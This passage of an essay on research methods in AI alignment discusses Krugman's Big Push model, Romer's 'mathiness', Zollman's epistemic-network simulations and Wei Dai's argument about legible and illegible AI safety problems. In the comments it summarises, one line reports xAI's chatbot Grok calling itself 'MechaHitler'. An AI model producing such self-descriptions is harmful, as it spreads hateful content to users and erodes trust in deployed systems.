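This is a good reason to look for new concepts, but not to keep them in private notation. Claude Shannon defined information in terms of ordinary probability, so mathematicians could examine his definition immediately. An inventor also can't tell alone whether a concept will survive strong optimisation. Mutual information is the right measure for making sure nothing is revealed, but as Bob's encrypted latent showed, it is the wrong one if the aim is to make information usable. Other people have to test the concept, as Gillen and Harwood tested the theorem about natural latents, and standard notation makes that easier.

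### Ideas that economists could not model

Economists argued for a long time about whether to wait for formal models. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, the economist Paul Krugman describes how his profession forgot a good idea because nobody could put it into equations.

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 underemployed farm workers into a new shoe factory. He argued that the factory would probably lose money on its own but make a profit if many other industries invested at the same time. A poor country could therefore stay poor until a "Big Push" started all the industries together.

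Krugman presents a simple model of this, based on a 1989 model by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Suppose 100 workers are available for each good, and each makes one unit by traditional methods. A modern factory needs 20 workers before it can make anything, plus half a worker per unit, and pays 1.5 times the traditional wage. Each unit sells for one traditional wage.

| | Units sold | Workers | Wage bill | Profit |
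|---|---|---|---|---|
| One modern factory | 100 | 70 | 105 | −5 |
| Modern factories for every good | 160 | 100 | 150 | +10 |

No entrepreneur wants to go first, even though they would all profit by moving together. This trap exists only when modern factories pay between about 1.43 and 1.6 times the traditional wage. At lower wages a single factory would be profitable, and at higher wages even a joint effort would fail.

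The argument depends on economies of scale, since the factory has to be large to be efficient. Large firms can influence prices, and until the 1970s economists had no general way to model an economy full of such firms. As standards of rigour rose, papers like Rosenstein-Rodan's became unpublishable. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, these ideas seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless". Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus labour, which left out economies of scale, inspired a huge literature because economists could model it.

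Krugman compares this to European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps had inaccurate coastlines but showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with some imaginary peoples. As mapmakers improved, they drew the coastlines accurately but stopped accepting second-hand reports, which left the interior blank. For a time, better methods left Europeans knowing less about the interior.

Krugman nevertheless thinks economists were basically right to insist on models. He says that ideas nobody has put into a model soon lose their influence. The leading development theorists Albert Hirschman and Gunnar Myrdal avoided formal models on principle, and their followers became marginal in the field. A model also shows what a conclusion depends on. The Big Push had seemed inevitable in verbal accounts, but the model shows that it depends on measurable quantities. Krugman admits, though, that economists are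 too quick to dismiss what nobody has formalised. He advises them to listen to people who have insights but no equations, although he couldn't think of any such insights that were being overlooked when he wrote. He suspects that progress requires a temporary loss of knowledge.

Rosenstein-Rodan's paper came 46 years before the 1989 model, which takes up three pages and, Krugman thinks, could have been written in 1955. Alignment researchers may not have that long. If they neglect a problem until someone has the right technique, and developers deploy dangerous systems first, the loss will be permanent. But the Big Push returned because economists translated it into formal models, while Hirschman's school, which had refused to do so, faded. Unlike that school, agent foundations researchers want mathematics and object only to some of the mathematics available.

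### Symbols as cover

Formal notation can also make a loose argument look rigorous. The economist Paul Romer named this style "mathiness" in his 2015 paper *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. A writer mixes words with symbols, as in real mathematical theory, but connects them so loosely that the equations do not support the words.

One of Romer's examples is a model with an input to production called "location". It has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe, yet a country's supply of it is assumed to be proportional to the number of residents. Romer asks whether an additional 70-year-old retiree would add as much of it as an additional five-year-old.

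Another concerns a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They describe two kinds of economy as "observationally equivalent". Roughly, one grows steadily, while the other doesn't grow until new knowledge arrives, which may happen arbitrarily rarely. Suppose both eventually grow at 2 per cent. If you fix how rare the knowledge is and wait long enough, the second economy will reach that rate. But if you fix the date, say a thousand years from now, and make the knowledge rare enough, the second economy will still not be growing. Anyone who measures growth has to do it on some date, so the two economies are not equivalent to an observer. Romer and others told Lucas and Moll, who kept the claim, and a leading journal published it.

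Romer also reports a slip in the proof of a 2009 paper by Lucas. The proof needs α/γ to be less than 1, but the same page contains the formula

γ = αγ / (γ + δ)

in which all the quantities are positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ must be greater than 1. This takes two lines of school algebra, and neither the colleagues who read the draft nor the referees and editors caught it. Romer does not call the slip mathiness, since anyone can make one. He takes it as a sign that readers of economic theory have stopped checking the mathematics.

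He fears this will get worse. Readers can't easily tell mathiness from real theory, so after wasting enough time on it they will stop trusting any paper with symbols in it. Authors will then have no reason to do the hard work of real theory. Economists call this a market for lemons, after a theory of how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market when buyers can't tell them apart.

The same confusion can arise in alignment. A reader who takes "power" in Turner and his colleagues' theorem to mean power over people will think the theorem proves more than it does.

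Romer wants economists to use mathematics more carefully, not to use less of it. In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, a post about the article, he warns that mathiness is harmful partly because it could turn economists against genuine mathematical theory. His own criticisms support this view, since he could identify the error about the two economies only because Lucas and Moll had written down a model. But people who know the same mathematics can still disagree about which work counts as mathiness. Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* applies the word to Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's critique of Thomas Piketty's work on wealth, a critique Romer had cited with approval.

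### When isolation helps

Good communication can also do harm, because a whole community may abandon a good idea at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested this with computer simulations in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*.

He begins with four medical researchers who think the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both happen to get a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four share their results, the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. Since the old treatment yields no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance that both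 get the discouraging result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have continued.

The simulations extend this to larger groups and many rounds. The old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, but the researchers know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every researcher tries her preferred treatment 1,000 times and updates her belief by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

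Zollman compared a *cycle*, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a *complete network*, in which everyone hears from everyone. He ran each simulation 10,000 times. The cycle reached the truth more often but took longer. A *wheel*, a cycle with one member connected to all the others, came between them. When he tried every network of up to six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable.

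A defender of agent foundations could cite this result in its favor. A well-connected field might drop a promising approach after a few early disappointments, but researchers who hear less from the rest of the field may keep working on it long enough to find out whether it works.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. It found that isolation helps only when the problem is hard, which in the model means the treatments are very similar, the group is small and each round produces little data. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

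If the success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, a researcher expects 501 or 499 successes in 1,000 trials, but chance typically moves the total by about 16, so she will often get a misleading result. If the rate is either 52.5 or 47.5 per cent, she expects 525 or 475 successes. That gap is about three times the typical variation, so she will rarely be misled.

Larger groups also gain little from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always reached it but took 1,977 rounds.

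Zollman had written in a footnote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same whatever the parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues corrected this, though they never found a case where the ranking reversed. They also point to better remedies that protect a good idea without making anyone ignore evidence. Some researchers can stubbornly continue with an unpopular approach, or the community can demand more data before abandoning one. The abstract of their 2016 preprint had called less contact "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract leaves this out. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman writes that even the simple question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer.

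The model describes people who choose between approaches on the basis of noisy results, so it applies less well to checking proofs. A valid counterexample disproves a theorem outright, and nobody benefits from hearing about it late. The case for isolation is therefore strongest when researchers are deciding which programme to pursue. Even then, a funder can support a few unpopular programmes without asking researchers to hide their work, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded MIRI despite the poor reviews.

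### Problems that are hard to state

A community that rewards clear problems may neglect obscure ones. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that work on the clear problems could then be harmful. He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which is different from whether an outside expert can check a claim. He assumes that these leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but will not wait for one they don't understand. Solving the legible problems could therefore lead them to deploy sooner, with the illegible ones still unsolved.

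Suppose a company will deploy its system as soon as it has solved the problems it knows about, which will take five years. Another problem, which its leaders don't understand, will take seven, so the company will deploy two years too early. If more researchers help solve the known problems in three years, it will deploy four years too early. But if someone makes the leaders understand the obscure problem, they will wait seven years. Dai concludes that making obscure problems legible should have the highest priority, ahead of solving problems of either kind.

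The most direct reply in the comments was that leaders will not wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies deploy systems despite known problems, solving those problems does little to speed up deployment and makes the deployed systems safer. Dai answered that one can restrict the argument to problems that would delay deployment.

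Other commenters questioned the line between the two kinds of problem. One observed that people often come to understand a problem gradually, and that working on it is a good way to help them understand it. Dai mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, that solving a well-understood problem may be a necessary step towards solving an obscure one. For instance, researchers might need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Another commenter thought the greater danger was that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

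The most awkward objection for Dai is that clear problems may be clear because they are real, and people may have good reason to neglect the obscure ones. Nobody could judge this without examples, and a commenter asked for some. Dai had left them out because he expected readers to dismiss any problem that was hard to see. He then wrote a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, and admitted that he felt some hopelessness about getting people to understand all of them.

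He wants people to explain obscure problems more clearly, so his argument doesn't support private vocabulary, but it does count against choosing problems by how well they fit existing mathematics. His list includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy. Neither can be obviously translated into MDPs or influence diagrams, so a funder that accepted only well-defined problems from established fields would probably fund neither.
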